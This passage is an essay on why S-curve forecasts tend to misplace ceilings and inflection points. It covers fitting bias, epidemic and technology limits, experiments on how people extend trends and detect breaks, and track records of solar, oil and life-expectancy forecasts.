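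More data do not always identify the curve's shape either. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* generated 22 daily measurements of a simulated tumour's radius, added realistic noise and fitted models with two to eight unknown parameters. The fitted curves looked the same. A standard statistical criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, ruled out only the most complicated model.

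Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, counted 29 curves that earlier work had recommended for forecasting new technologies, and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. In their simulations, identifying a plausible class was easier than identifying the best single curve. They therefore averaged forecasts from several curves, and the average tended to be more accurate than the individual forecasts. Averaging protects against picking one bad curve, but if all the candidates set the ceiling too low, the average will also be too low.

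In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam (2001) concluded that no single model suits every process and that simple models tend to forecast better than complex ones. They also recommend judging a model by its short-term forecasts, which is sensible later on but does little to reveal the ceiling early. At 5% of the ceiling, logistic and exponential forecasts for one initial doubling time ahead differ by only 5%, a gap that noise in the data can easily hide.

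### Why fitted bends land near the present

In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier added noise to points on a randomly chosen S-curve and animated the best-fitting S-curve as more points arrived. The fit was very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle section, with more than 40 points available. It matched the true curve only once the data began to level off. This was an easy test because the data came from the kind of curve she was fitting.

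Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion and refitted a logistic curve as it spread. The fitted inflection point stayed near the present, moving later as the contagion grew. Because a logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level.

Early data do not show where the bend will come, partly because a logistic curve is almost straight near its midpoint. If a series stops accelerating for a while, because of noise, a reporting delay or an infected group that has run out of new contacts, it looks like the middle of a logistic curve. The fitted curve then has its inflection point there, with as much growth ahead as there has been so far. When growth picks up again, the next fit moves the inflection point later and raises the ceiling. If a series shows no slowdown, the fit gives an enormous ceiling or none, and a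 forecaster is unlikely to publish that as an S-curve forecast. Published ceilings will therefore come disproportionately from series that happened to look as if they were bending.

Treating twice the current level as a lower bound on the ceiling works if absolute growth is still rising and the curve's inflection point comes at or below half the ceiling. The logistic and Gompertz curves meet the second condition. On a Gompertz curve before its inflection point, the true ceiling is more than 2.7 times the current level. The rule can fail when the inflection point comes later. In the Richards family with β = 2, growth is still accelerating at 55% of the ceiling, where doubling the current level gives 110% of the true ceiling.

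Software that fits S-curves has a related bias. According to Modis, any program will make the fitted curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. He recommends running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, which usually gives the most weight to recent data. He adds that this must stay "within reason", so the forecaster must already have some idea of what ceiling is reasonable.

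Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured the bias for the Bass model of how new products spread. Earlier studies had often estimated a ceiling close to the number of people who had already adopted by the last observation. Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the model to twelve innovations as data accumulated. When the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, the imitation rate b fell by about 10%, and the rate a, at which people buy without imitating others, rose by about 15%. If the same relation holds while the number of adopters doubles, the estimated ceiling rises by about 43%.

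A real market can grow, which would also make the estimated ceiling rise. Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore repeated the exercise on simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, with a fixed ceiling, and found drifts of about the same size. In conditions typical of marketing, the fit could put the ceiling 20% too low and the imitation rate 30% too high. They attribute these errors to data that contain too little information for the number of parameters. When they fitted more flexible models with extra parameters to six innovations, the drift was larger.

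The estimated ceiling also rose during the South Carolina measles outbreak. The three-point formula, applied to the latest three Tuesday totals, gives no sensible ceiling on 13 January, because growth had just sped up. Its first usable estimate is 828 cases on 20 January, when the outbreak had already reached 65% of its final total of 997. On the next three Tuesdays it gives 908, 962 and 1,015. Between 20 January and 10 February, cases rose by 44% and the estimated ceiling by 23%, close to the ratio that Van den Bulte and Lilien found for new products.

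Fitted ceilings do not always drift upward. In *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) used simulations and twelve real adoption series to show that the drift in the Bass estimates depends on the skew of the adoption curve. If adoption has a longer tail of late buyers than the Bass model allows, the estimated imitation rate rises instead of falling as data arrive. Adding a standard 20% to every fitted ceiling would therefore make some forecasts worse.

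### How much of the curve is enough

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) reports some 35,000 fits to simulated data. It tabulates the uncertainty of each parameter by the error per data point, the share of the curve that the data cover and the desired confidence level. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. Modis's 2007 article gives much the same rule with 95% confidence.

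That result shows that S-curve fits are useful by the midpoint. But to use the tables, a forecaster has to know what share of the curve the data cover. Modis's version of the rule refers to half of the *fitted* curve. Early fits tend to put the present near the midpoint, so a forecaster whose data reach only 10% of the true ceiling can easily conclude that they cover half the curve and that the 20% margin applies. The tables also assume that growth is logistic.

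Modis reports that his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, even though he had corrected for the bias towards low ceilings. When critics published the error, he replied that 18% was within the expected range for data with 10% uncertainty at 95% confidence. This is a fair defence of a single forecast, but the error was in the direction his own account of the bias predicts.

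Other rules are stricter. In *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, Modis mentions researchers who trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) reports a lesson from fitting models of how strongly patients respond to drugs, which is to distrust any fit whose data stop short of 95% of the maximum effect. Experimenters can often reach that level by raising the dose, but forecasters would have to wait until growth was almost over.

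A close fit to past data does not show where the bend will come. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* reports logistic fits to French COVID-19 counts from March 2020 that all had an R² above 0.99, but leaving out the most recent days moved the fitted curve considerably.

### What outside knowledge can add

Crozier and Armstrong both conclude that S-curve forecasts need information from outside the series. Crozier suggests looking for physical limits on the growth rate, or for a reasonable independent estimate of the final level. Armstrong points out that the ceiling is sometimes much easier to work out than the turning point. If the ceiling is known, he recommends drawing the pure exponential first and then judging how the real curve will depart from it.

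On a logistic curve, the early exponential, extended forward, reaches the ceiling L at t₀, the moment when the real series reaches half of L. A forecaster who knows the growth rate and the ceiling can therefore find the date of the inflection point by extending the exponential to L. If growth instead stays fully exponential up to half the ceiling, the inflection point comes one doubling time earlier. The forecaster still doesn't know the damping function, but in these two cases the choice moves the date by only one doubling time, the same amount as a twofold error in the ceiling.

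For an epidemic, the obvious limit is the size of the population. A tighter one needs R0, the average number of people whom each infected person infects when nobody is immune. If people mix at random, the number infected at any one time starts to fall when a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population has caught the disease. Armstrong uses this herd immunity threshold to estimate the ceiling, but the epidemic overshoots it, because the people infected at the peak go on to infect others. In the standard model, the share z that eventually catches the disease solves

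z = 1 − e^(−R0·z)

For an R0 of 1.7, the threshold is 41% of the population and the final share is 69%.

The growth rate alone does not give R0. In the same model, R0 = 1 + kD, where D is the average time a person is infectious. An outbreak growing at 0.7 per week has an R0 of 1.7 if people are infectious for one week and 2.4 if they are infectious for two. In a town of 100,000 with no immunity, that means 69,000 or 88,000 eventual infections. Medical knowledge that the infectious period is between one and two weeks therefore narrows the ceiling to that range, which early case counts alone cannot do.

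But forecasts usually concern reported cases, which brings back much of the uncertainty. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* explains that the early growth rate is the same whatever constant fraction of infections officials record, so that fraction cannot be estimated from early counts. The lower of the two ceilings becomes 34,500 reported cases if officials record one infection in two, and 6,900 if they record one in ten.

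Prior immunity causes a similar problem. If half of the town is already immune, the growth rate of 0.7 per week describes spread among the other half, and the ceiling falls by half. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* shows that when the infection rate, the reporting fraction and the immune share are all unknown, many combinations produce the same initial growth rate and the same final number of reported cases. A forecaster cannot tell these combinations apart even with the complete curve, and needs other data, such as blood tests for antibodies in a random sample of residents.

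The ceiling on reported cases is thus the population multiplied by the share who can catch the disease, the fraction of those who eventually will, and the fraction of infections that officials record. Early growth data help estimate only the fraction of susceptible people who will eventually catch it. In South Carolina, where most of those who fell ill were unvaccinated, the number of unvaccinated residents would have been a better starting point than the county's population. A forecaster would still have had to guess how many of them the virus would reach before quarantine and new vaccinations stopped it.

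Adoption of a technology sometimes has a simpler limit. If 10% of households own a product, the share can rise at most tenfold, which leaves at most 3.3 doublings. A company's revenue has no such limit, and Modis shows how much the forecast then depends on judgment. He fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its total revenue since the company began, and got very different forecasts. Fitting quarterly revenue assumes that Microsoft is a permanent institution whose revenue will settle at a steady level, while fitting total revenue assumes that it is like a product whose sales will eventually die away. In 2007 he preferred the second approach because he thought the company's niche "could well be half full at present".

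## Experiments on how people extend trends and detect breaks

Without instructions, people follow neither rule. When asked for the next few values of a rising series, most people continue the rise, but they tend to add similar amounts each time instead of multiplying by the latest growth factor. If the series is steep, they add too little. Psychologists call this trend damping. The further ahead people forecast a rising series, the further their forecasts fall below the trend line.

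### Why people damp trends

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, compared three explanations for why people damp trends. People may start from the last data point and adjust too little for the trend. Damping may be an artefact of experiments that mix many series, because someone unsure of one slope can sensibly lean towards the average slope seen so far. Or people may have learned that real growth usually slows, in which case damping is an adaptation to S-curves. Damping trends also improves statistical forecasts of real series at longer lead times.

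Adjusting too little can only put forecasts of a rising series below the trend line. An artefact of mixing series should disappear when each person sees only one.

In the first experiment, internet volunteers saw graphs of 50 past sales figures and clicked on the values they expected for the next eight periods. After each graph they saw the true continuation, which always followed the same curve. The analysis covers 662 people, who each did this 20 times. They forecast too low on steep, accelerating curves. On curves that were flattening out, they often forecast too high, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. Both errors were larger when the points were noisier. The experiment had two versions with two curves in common, and people gave higher forecasts for those two when the other curves they saw were steeper.

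The second experiment used straight lines, and participants earned extra for accuracy. One group saw the five gentlest lines and another the five steepest, so both groups saw the lines with slopes of 3.0 and 3.8. The table gives the average slopes that the 243 participants forecast when noise was low.

| True slope (pixels per period) | Forecast by the group with gentler lines | Forecast by the group with steeper lines |
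|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | |
| 3.0 | 2.80 | 3.03 |
| 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.68 |
| 4.6 | | 4.15 |
| 5.4 | | 4.95 |
| 6.2 | | 5.42 |

On the steepest line, people forecast 87% of the true slope, or 79% when the points were noisier. The break rule would give a slope of zero, so even here they came much closer to continuing the trend than to ending it. On the gentlest line, they forecast about one and a half times the true slope. A pull towards the average line can explain this overestimate, but insufficient adjustment cannot.

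In the third experiment each person saw only one series, so their forecasts could not be pulled towards the average of several. The 965 people in the analysis still forecast too low on straight and accelerating series, so mixing series cannot fully explain damping. On decelerating series they forecast slightly too high. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to the growth they usually encounter, and therefore damp steeper trends and exaggerate shallower ones.

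Much of the argument against insufficient adjustment depends on the result for decelerating series, because in the first two experiments the pull towards the average could have produced the high forecasts. But the effect is not significant among all 450 people who saw a decelerating series, and becomes clear only when everyone who made an outlying forecast is excluded, which leaves 339. A simpler habit of extending the series in a straight line could also produce the result. On average, people's forecasts were close to straight lines even when the series was curved, and a straight continuation of a flattening curve ends up above the curve.

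The data therefore rule out a pure artefact but only modestly favour adaptation over insufficient adjustment. A mixture of insufficient adjustment and a pull towards the average would fit most of the results. A 1983 study by Keren, cited by Harvey and Reimers, provides better evidence that experience matters. Canadians and Israelis forecast food prices from a table of prices that had risen exponentially for four years. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, damped the trend much less.

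Damping on straight lines does not appear in every experiment. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend scatterplots and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. Averaging may explain part of the difference. In the table's group with gentler lines, the over- and underestimates almost cancel out, so the average forecast slope is 2.22 against a true average of 2.2.

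Whether damping improves a forecast on an S-curve depends on the stage of growth. Measured over one initial doubling time, the next increase on a logistic curve is 1.4 times the last one at 25% of the ceiling, but only 0.71 times at 75%. A forecaster who expects the next increase to be 87% of the last, as people did on the steepest line, will forecast too low at 25% of the ceiling, about right at 60% and too high at 75%.

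### Underestimating compound growth

People also underestimate how quickly a quantity grows when it is repeatedly multiplied, an error known as exponential growth bias. In the best-known experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974, and asked for its value in 1979. If the index kept growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year, it would reach roughly 22,000, whereas adding the last yearly increase of 93 five more times would give only 613. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants answered less than half the exponential figure, and two-thirds answered less than a tenth of it.

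Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, fit such answers with a simple model in which people multiply by a constant factor that is too small. If the true factor is e^b, they use αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, someone looking at the pollution index would multiply by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72. Showing people more data points did not improve their forecasts.

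The 1975 experiment cannot distinguish poor arithmetic from a belief that pollution growth would slow. Its "correct" answer assumes that growth continues, but five early points cannot show whether it will. In a cleaner test, researchers tell people the growth rate and ask them to work out the result.

Schonger and Sele ran such a test during the COVID-19 pandemic, in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021). They told one group of just over 100 people that infections were growing by 26% a day, and a similar group that infections were doubling every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate. The correct answer for both groups was about a million cases, which is what 974 cases grow to in 30 days. The median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day, without compounding, gives about 8,600, so the typical person in the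 first group allowed for only a little compounding. Giving the second group a doubling time made the calculation much easier, but that group's median was still too low by a factor of four.

Splitting the calculation into steps also helps. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) gave Americans the current number of infections in March 2020, told them it was doubling every three days and asked for the number 15 days later. Some participants first guessed the number at three-day intervals. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who guessed the final number directly, although both groups had the same information.

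In another experiment, Lammers and colleagues asked participants to estimate the case totals of the previous five days. On average, they overestimated the first three totals and underestimated the last two, so they underestimated growth over the period by 45.7%. Beliefs about a future slowdown cannot explain this error, since the growth had already happened.

The way a series is presented also changes the error. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people extended epidemic curves. Their underestimates were largest on ordinary scales and later in the epidemic, while forecasts on logarithmic scales were much closer. But *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found that people can also overestimate on a logarithmic scale. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, considerably reduced the underestimation by presenting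 growth as a falling series. Even so, only about a quarter of the people who worked with numbers instead of graphs answered correctly.

Damping and exponential growth bias both produce low forecasts, but they are different errors. Damping occurs even on straight lines, where there is nothing to compound, and it can reflect a reasonable belief that growth will slow. Exponential growth bias occurs even when people know the growth rate. Someone with this bias can accept that an outbreak will keep doubling every week and still forecast too few cases. Using doubling times and intermediate steps corrects the arithmetic, but it doesn't help a forecaster judge whether the doubling will continue.

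The bias can also offset a forecaster's failure to expect a slowdown. Someone who expects growth to continue unchanged, but thinks of it as equal additions, will be about right at the midpoint of a logistic curve. In South Carolina on 13 January, this mistake would have produced a much better forecast than correctly compounding the latest growth factor.

### Noticing that a process has changed

Forecasters also have to judge whether a surprising number means that a trend has broken. Massey and Wu (2005) studied this judgment in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. In their experiment, a computer starts with an urn of mostly red balls and, before each draw, may switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. Participants know the mix in both urns and the chance of a switch, and after each draw they state the probability that the switch has happened. The chance of a switch is a break hazard, the probability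 that a trend ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now.

In one trial, the red urn contains 60% red balls, the blue urn contains 40%, and the break hazard is 5%. The computer draws three red balls and then three blue ones. The correct probability of a switch develops as follows:

- Before the first ball, the probability is 5%, or odds of 5 to 95. A red ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the red urn, so it divides these odds by 1.5, and the probability falls to 3.4%.
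- Before the second ball, the computer may switch again. Adding 5% of the remaining 96.6% gives 8.2%, and the second red ball lowers this to 5.6%. After the third it is 7.1%.
- Each blue ball multiplies the odds by 1.5. With the 5% hazard added before every draw, the probability rises to 17%, 28% and finally 41%.

Three blue balls in a row look like a break, but the urns are so similar that no break is still the better bet.

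In another trial, the urns contain 80% and 20% red balls, and the hazard is 15%. The balls drawn are red, red, blue, red, blue, red. The correct probability of a switch is 42%, almost the same as in the first trial, even though little seems to have changed, with four of the six balls red, including the last. With a hazard of 15%, the chance of a switch during six draws was 62% before any ball was drawn.

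Massey and Wu had 32 students judge sequences like these, chosen so that the correct final probabilities were similar for every combination of urns and hazards. The students tended to give probabilities that were too high when the urns were similar and breaks were rare, and too low when the urns were different and breaks were common. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people react mainly to the balls they see and give too little weight to how informative the balls are and how often breaks happen.

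Whether people react too much or too little overall depends on the task. In a study where 40 people stated probabilities after every ball, they reacted too little to blue balls in 11 of 12 conditions. With the most distinct urns and the most frequent breaks, they should typically have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points after a blue ball, but raised them by 12. When 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. On average, they first bet on blue when the probability of a switch was only 11% with similar urns and rare breaks, but 90% with distinct urns and common breaks.

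*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* found a similar pattern with 30 people. One of the study's reviewers proposed a different explanation, that people pull each hazard and each mix of balls towards the average they have seen in the experiment. Neighbouring lines had a similar effect on forecasts in Harvey and Reimers's experiments. If the reviewer is right, part of system neglect may come from giving each person several conditions. But Massey and Wu mention preliminary studies in which people stayed in one condition, and experience improved their performance only slightly.

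A long growth trend with noisy data and rare breaks resembles the experimental condition in which people were too quick to see breaks. If the result also holds for professionals, those who follow such trends should tend to announce a slowdown too early, as some agencies have done.

### How people read a series of forecasts

People look for trends in forecasts too. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, told Norwegian students about a fictional climate scientist who had forecast a sea-level rise of 20 cm by 2100 and later raised this to 40 cm. On average, the students expected the next forecast to be 50 cm. Other students, who read that the forecast had fallen from 60 to 40 cm, expected an average of 37 cm. After only two forecasts, 64% of the first group and 53% of the second expected another revision in the same direction.

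Hohle and Teigen call this the trend effect and found it in five studies. One possible reason is that human experts change their minds too slowly, so one revision justifies expecting another in the same direction. To test this, Hohle and Teigen told some of 243 American participants that the forecasts came from a computer model. Most people still expected the revisions to continue, and only 10% of all participants repeated the latest forecast. In another study, people who read that a city's earthquake risk had risen from 20% to 35% expected the next estimate to be 40%. People who read that the risk had fallen from 60% to 45% expected a lower figure, 36%, even though their city's current risk was higher.

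Hohle and Teigen argue that the latest forecast is normally the best guess of the next one, because an expert who already expected to raise the forecast again would have raised it further now. This argument works if the forecaster has no predictable bias, but forecasts from fitted S-curves are often biased in a predictable direction. In the measles outbreak, the ceiling estimated from the latest three counts rose three weeks in a row, so a reader who saw the first increase and expected more would have been right. Expecting a trend in forecasts to continue is therefore sensible if the forecaster's method is known to drift in that direction.

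### What changes for a professional with one long series

In most of these experiments, the experimenter decided the correct answer. Harvey and Reimers generated series that always continued along the same curve, so damping could only add to the error. A real series may slow down, and a damped forecast may then be more accurate than the trend line. The experiments measure how far people's forecasts depart from the curve, not how accurate they would be on real growth.

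The lead times were also short. Even the steepest curve in Harvey and Reimers's first experiment rose by only about a third over the eight periods people had to forecast. Such experiments provide little evidence about forecasts several doublings ahead, where the two rules differ most.

Professionals can use a spreadsheet, so exponential growth bias should affect their calculations less than it affects volunteers' quick guesses. They also know things about their series that participants could not know about an invented sales graph, such as how many customers are left or whether a new factory is about to open. This knowledge can improve their forecasts, but it also gives them more reasons to expect the outcome they prefer. In Harvey and Reimers's third experiment, labels alone had some effect, with people giving higher forecasts when the graph was labeled as profits than when it was labeled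 as losses.

Massey and Wu told their participants the break hazard, which nobody knows for a real trend. A forecaster who has followed one series for 20 years may have seen a single break or none, too few to estimate the hazard. The forecaster has to estimate it from other series and decide which of them are comparable. Participants also saw dozens of short sequences and often learned the answer within seconds, while a professional may wait years to find out whether a slowdown was a break or noise.

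Errors also have different consequences in business than in the experiments. The ball experiments paid equally for recognising a break and for recognising that nothing had changed. Massey and Wu point out that a company changing strategy has to pay for new facilities and skills, and that managers who have invested in the old trend may be slow to accept that it has ended. A professional may therefore see a break and still leave the published forecast unchanged.

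## Published forecasts checked against what happened

Professional forecasters publish dated numbers, which anyone can later compare with the outcome. The agencies and companies that forecast solar power have the best-known record of predicting a slowdown too early.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects how much solar capacity the world will add each year, in gigawatts (GW), in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. In early 2016 the agency projected about 50 GW a year, with growth levelling off from 2017 and then declining, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). The world added about 75 GW in 2016. In 2018 the agency's main projection was that additions would fall to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA counted 605 GW of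 additions in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, plots the IEA's successive solar outlooks on one chart, where they appear as flat lines branching off the steep curve of actual data. Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* notes that the IEA raises the starting point every year to match the latest data, but the line that follows stays flat.

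This is the break rule applied to annual additions. For total capacity, it means repeating the last absolute increase, which works at the midpoint of an S-curve but gives too low a forecast before it. The extrapolation rule would have done better. Annual additions grew from about 30 GW in 2011 to about 100 GW in 2018, and repeating that growth factor over the next seven years gives roughly 330 GW for 2025. That is too low by a factor of 1.8, while a flat forecast is too low by a factor of six.

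The IEA maintains that its outlooks contain scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario shows what would follow from a given set of policies, without predicting that governments will keep them. The 2018 figure comes from the New Policies Scenario, which, according to Koomey, assumes that governments keep their current policies and renew them when they expire. Many governments later adopted stronger policies, so part of the gap reflects those changes rather than an error in the scenario.

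But the scenario still has to be right about what the policies would lead to, and Koomey finds its logic odd. If policy drove the earlier growth, keeping the policy should let the growth continue. Panel costs also fall by 20–25% each time the total ever produced doubles. The world had about 500 GW of solar at the end of 2018. Even if it added a constant 100 GW a year, that total would double by 2023 and again by 2033, which would make panels 36–44% cheaper and should lead people to buy more than 100 GW a year.

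The size of the gap also counts against the IEA's defence, because none of the agency's policy assumptions would have brought the forecast close to what happened. The 2018 outlook included a scenario with much more ambitious climate policies, and by Koomey's account its annual additions in 2040 were about twice those in the New Policies Scenario. That would be around 200 GW a year, a third of what the world added in 2025.

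Companies that sell predictions cannot give the IEA's reply, and their solar forecasts were also too low. In 2019, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to reach at most 120–125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The same year, BloombergNEF, another research firm, forecast 124–157 GW for 2021, which it later raised to 160–209 GW. BloombergNEF has acknowledged that its forecasts were almost always either close to actual installations or well below them.

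Additions rose again in 2025, but the trend broke in 2026 and they are now falling. pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) lists the firm's successive forecasts for 2026, which were 753 GW in early 2025, 649 GW that December and 584 GW ten months later. On 30 November 2026 the firm cut the figure to 556 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). That would be 15% below the 655 GW it counted for 2025. If that estimate holds, BloombergNEF's early 2025 forecast was 35% too high, after years in which its forecasts had been too low.

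China accounts for the whole decline. Developers there used to receive fixed payments for their electricity and must now compete in auctions. Chinese installations in the first nine months of 2026 were 55% lower than a year before, according to the IEA figures in Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). BloombergNEF expects China to install 243 GW in 2026, after 383 GW in 2025. Subtracting these figures from the world totals leaves 272 GW for the rest of the world in 2025 and 313 GW in 2026, an increase of 15%. A single policy change therefore broke the world trend, while installations outside China kept growing.

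The industry association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW in 2025 and, in June 2026, expected 612 GW for 2026. Its growth figures, reported in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*, can be used to test both rules one year ahead.

| Year | Forecast repeating the last growth factor | Forecast of no change | Additions (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 836 | 452 | 595 |
| 2025 | 783 | 595 | 664 |
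| 2026 | 741 | 664 | 612 (expected) |

For forecasts made one year ahead, a flat line was closer than the extrapolation rule in all three years after 2023, including two in which additions set records. Additions had jumped by 85% in 2023, and a forecaster who expected another such jump would have been wrong. Critics of the IEA's flat forecasts were right about the years up to 2023 and about long lead times.

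The IEA also publishes medium-term reports, which it does call forecasts. In October 2025 it forecast nearly 600 GW of additions for that year, a slight slowdown from 2026 to 2028, and almost 700 GW in 2030 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). The 2025 figure was right to within about 1%, and the slowdown came on time but was more than slight. In its next report, the agency forecasts 3,600 GW for 2026–2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). This averages 600 GW a year, so the agency is again projecting additions at about the latest record level.

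It is too early to say whether 2026 is a dip or the inflection point. pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026) cites the analytics firm GlobalData, which counts an earlier fall in 2018, while SolarPower Europe counts 2026 as the first contraction in over 20 years. If GlobalData is right, annual additions have fallen once before and then grown about sixfold. Solar power supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, so if electricity demand stayed constant, solar output could grow at most twelvefold, or by 3.6 doublings. SolarPower Europe expects growth to resume in 2027 and additions to reach 864 GW in 2030.

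### Oil

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He used an S-curve and took its ceiling from geologists' estimates that the United States would eventually produce 150 to 200 billion barrels, rather than from the production data, so his forecast followed neither rule.

If the total amount of oil extracted follows an S-curve towards a ceiling, annual production is the slope of that curve, a bell shape that peaks near the halfway point. By 1956 American wells had produced a little over 50 billion barrels. With a ceiling of 200 billion, the halfway point was nearly 50 billion barrels away, or about 16 years at 3 billion barrels a year. Lowering the ceiling to 150 billion made the peak only about five years earlier. A rough estimate of the ceiling was therefore enough to date the peak, because the country had already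 extracted a quarter to a third of the total.

US crude output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, about 17% above Hubbert's curve. It then fell to 5.0 million by 2008, with a partial recovery when Alaskan oil arrived. For almost four decades, Hubbert's was probably the most successful S-curve forecast anyone had made. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale at a profit. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024. Shale replaced the ceiling Hubbert had used with a higher one, as jets had done for the airspeed record.

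The world forecasts went wrong much sooner. According to Sandberg and colleagues, Hubbert expected global production to peak between 1985 and 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. Production in 2000 was about twice that and still rising. *The End of Cheap Oil*, published in 1998 by the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, predicted that the decline would begin before 2010. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert, predicted that production would peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. World crude output rose from about 74 million barrels a day in 2005 to about 83 million in 2018.

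Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of such forecasts and found that they repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in oil production that did not arrive. They point out that conditions for forecasting were good, because data on oil production are plentiful, the amount in the ground is finite, and extraction must eventually become too expensive. The forecasters were right about these facts but still got the date wrong, because the facts don't show how much oil future technology and prices will make worth extracting.

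Many of these forecasts were about conventional oil, which excludes shale and tar sands. The IEA has put the peak of conventional crude at 2008, which would make Campbell and Laherrère's forecast rather good. But their readers mostly wanted to know whether the world was about to run short of oil, and oil from shale and tar sands adds to the supply.

Someone who trusts each new estimate of the peak ends up close to the break rule, always expecting growth to stop within a few years. For a series that grows as slowly as oil production, the resulting error is small. A flat forecast made in 2005 was 11% too low by 2018. Extrapolating the trend was almost as inaccurate. World output had been about 60 million barrels a day in 1992, so repeating the growth from 1992 to 2005 would have given 91 million for 2018, about 9% too high. Some peak-oil forecasters also predicted a steep decline, and they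 did worse than a flat forecast.

### Life expectancy

Forecasters repeatedly predicted limits to life expectancy, but it rose past them. The rise then slowed just as demographers had come to trust that it would continue.

In 1928 Louis Dublin, a statistician at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, tried to calculate the highest life expectancy that a population could reach. He took the lowest death rate that seemed attainable at each age and combined them into a life table, which gave a limit of 64.75 years. American life expectancy was then about 57 years. But life expectancy for women in New Zealand, for which Dublin had no data, had already passed his limit in 1921.

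In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) collected published limits on life expectancy and found that populations exceeded them, on average, five years after publication. One of the more recent limits came from Jay Olshansky and colleagues, who wrote in 1990 that remaining life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 years without a breakthrough against ageing. Japanese women passed 35 years in 1996.

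Oeppen and Vaupel compared proposed ceilings on life expectancy with the trend in the highest female life expectancy in any country for each year since 1840. This record rose from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000. It increased by 0.243 years per calendar year, and a straight line explained 99% of the variation. They argued that the rise would be slowing if life expectancy were close to a limit, and they found no slowdown. If the line continued, the record would reach 100 in about six decades.

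Their forecast applies the extrapolation rule to a straight line, assuming a constant yearly gain instead of a constant growth factor. Data on Japanese women, who held the record for life expectancy in 2000, allow a rough check. The forecasts below start from that year's figure of 84.6 years, and the outcomes come from the Japanese health ministry.

| Year | Trend line | No change since 2000 | Actual |
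|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 87.0 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| 2019 | 89.2 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| 2024 | 90.4 | 84.6 | 87.1 |

The trend line was too high from the start, but until 2019 it was closer than a flat forecast. By 2024 the trend line was off by 3.3 years and the flat forecast by 2.5. COVID-19 explains some of the change between 2019 and 2024. Women in Hong Kong also live about a year longer than women in Japan, and the trend line would still be closer if measured against them. Either way, the trend line had fitted for 160 years and was more than a year and a half too high within two decades.

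Two later studies found the same slowdown on a larger scale. One of them, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), examined the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall. It concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine slows ageing itself. Olshansky, the lead researcher, also proposed the 1990 limit that was exceeded after six years.

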